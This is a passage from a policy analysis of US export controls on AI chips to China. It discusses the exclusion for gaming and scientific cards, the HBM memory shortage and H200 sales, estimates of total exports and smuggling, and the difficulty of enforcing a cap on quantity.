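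The exclusion doesn't help scientific computing, because supercomputers are in data centres. Like decode, weather forecasting and fluid simulation often do little arithmetic per byte, so their users also want fast memory. NEC's card is over the limit even though its TPP is only about 200, a twelfth of the H20's. US rules may not apply to this Japanese product, but a similar American one would need a licence. Officials might see that as intended, since the government justified the H20 letter by citing its concern about Chinese supercomputers.

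Leaving gaming cards unrestricted also creates a security risk. Gupta and colleagues note that Nvidia's driver stopped RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly, which made them less useful in groups. In 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. released modified drivers that removed the restriction. Gupta and colleagues value China's gaming-hardware market at $33 billion in 2023, which gives chipmakers a strong reason to keep designing cards just below any limit. Rules based on chip architecture could separate gaming cards from AI chips more reliably than marketing does, though mainly for training and prefill.

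### The memory shortage

In 2026 chip exports also began to compete with American buyers for memory. The House Select Committee on China (2026) published a letter that its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Lutnick on 14 January, the day after BIS released its new policy. Moolenaar pointed out that the H200 uses the same HBM3E memory as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to make the rest with memory that American customers also needed.

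Nvidia disagreed, saying it could fill all approved H200 orders without affecting other products or customers, according to Finviz. TrendForce's *Memory Crunch Won't Hit NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, didn't expect the memory shortage to affect the company's operations.

Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) separates existing stock from new production. It finds only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive American buyers of chips. Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the H200s already in data centres remained busy, and some American customers might have bought more at the price offered to China.

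There was strong evidence that newly produced chips compete for supply. All three HBM makers had sold out for 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its new Vera Rubin chips, which suggests that the two compete for capacity.

An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so 100,000 H200s use as much memory as 75,000 B200s. The Institute for Progress estimates that for every unit of processing performance China gains from H200s, the United States gives up 1.7 units. This is a maximum, because it assumes that HBM makers can't increase output at all.

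The exchange is less lopsided when measured by memory. Three-quarters of a B200 has 6,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with the H200's 4,800, so the United States loses 1.25 times as much bandwidth as China gains. The capacities are almost equal, at 144 and 141 gigabytes.

A cap on the total gigabytes of HBM exported would fit the shortage better than a bandwidth limit for each chip, which the shortage doesn't support, because a stack exported in a slow chip is as unavailable to American buyers as one in a fast chip. The shortage also isn't a reason to restrict China in particular, since a chip sold to Europe uses just as much memory. It may ease when SK Hynix and Micron open new factories, but not before 2027. In September, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) still described shortages across industries, and in November, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026)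 discussed American companies that were considering Chinese DRAM.

### Total quantity

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the January 2026 policy fails however BIS applies it. He says a strict reading would block most or all sales, and a loose one would ignore dangers acknowledged in the rule. One reason he gives is the memory shortage: HBM makers can't quickly increase supply, so exporters will struggle to show that Chinese orders have no effect on American ones. Yet the Commerce Department would find it difficult, if not impossible, to prove that a certification was knowingly false. He has the same doubt about promises to keep the Chinese military off the systems of buyers such as Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

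McGuire's larger concern is volume. He estimates that the cap allows about a million H200s, which would increase the AI computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 per cent compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. CNAS (2026) estimates almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, over twice expected Chinese production. The Institute for Progress estimates up to a million chips, about four times Chinese production. The three estimates of American exports are close, so the comparisons differ mostly because each assumes a different level of Chinese production.

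A million H200s have a total memory bandwidth of 4.8 million terabytes per second, compared with about 3.9 million for all of Huawei's 2026 chips, based on Epoch AI's production estimates. The H200s would therefore more than double the bandwidth that Huawei adds this year. The increase is smaller than McGuire's partly because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make a lot of chips, and half of those are 950PRs with slow memory.

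None of these totals includes smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, about as many chips as the legal cap allows. The estimate relies on private data. The trade statistics published with it show a large gap between Chinese and Taiwanese figures, but those figures also include ordinary servers. BIS evidently considers diversion a serious problem, since its November rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies (Morrison Foerster).

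If these numbers are roughly right, the number of chips exported matters more than a modest change in the bandwidth limit. Lowering the January ceiling from 6,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second would exclude the MI325X but still allow the H200, which accounts for nearly all the expected sales. Halving the volume cap would lower it by half a million chips. McGuire would go further and deny all AI chip exports to China, which would make the choice between TPP and memory as the basis for limits irrelevant.

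A cap on quantity is harder to enforce, however. A laboratory can measure one chip's bandwidth before it leaves the United States, but BIS can't enforce a cap without reliable sales figures and some idea of how many chips reach China illegally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that even the licensed H200s are difficult to audit once they are in China.
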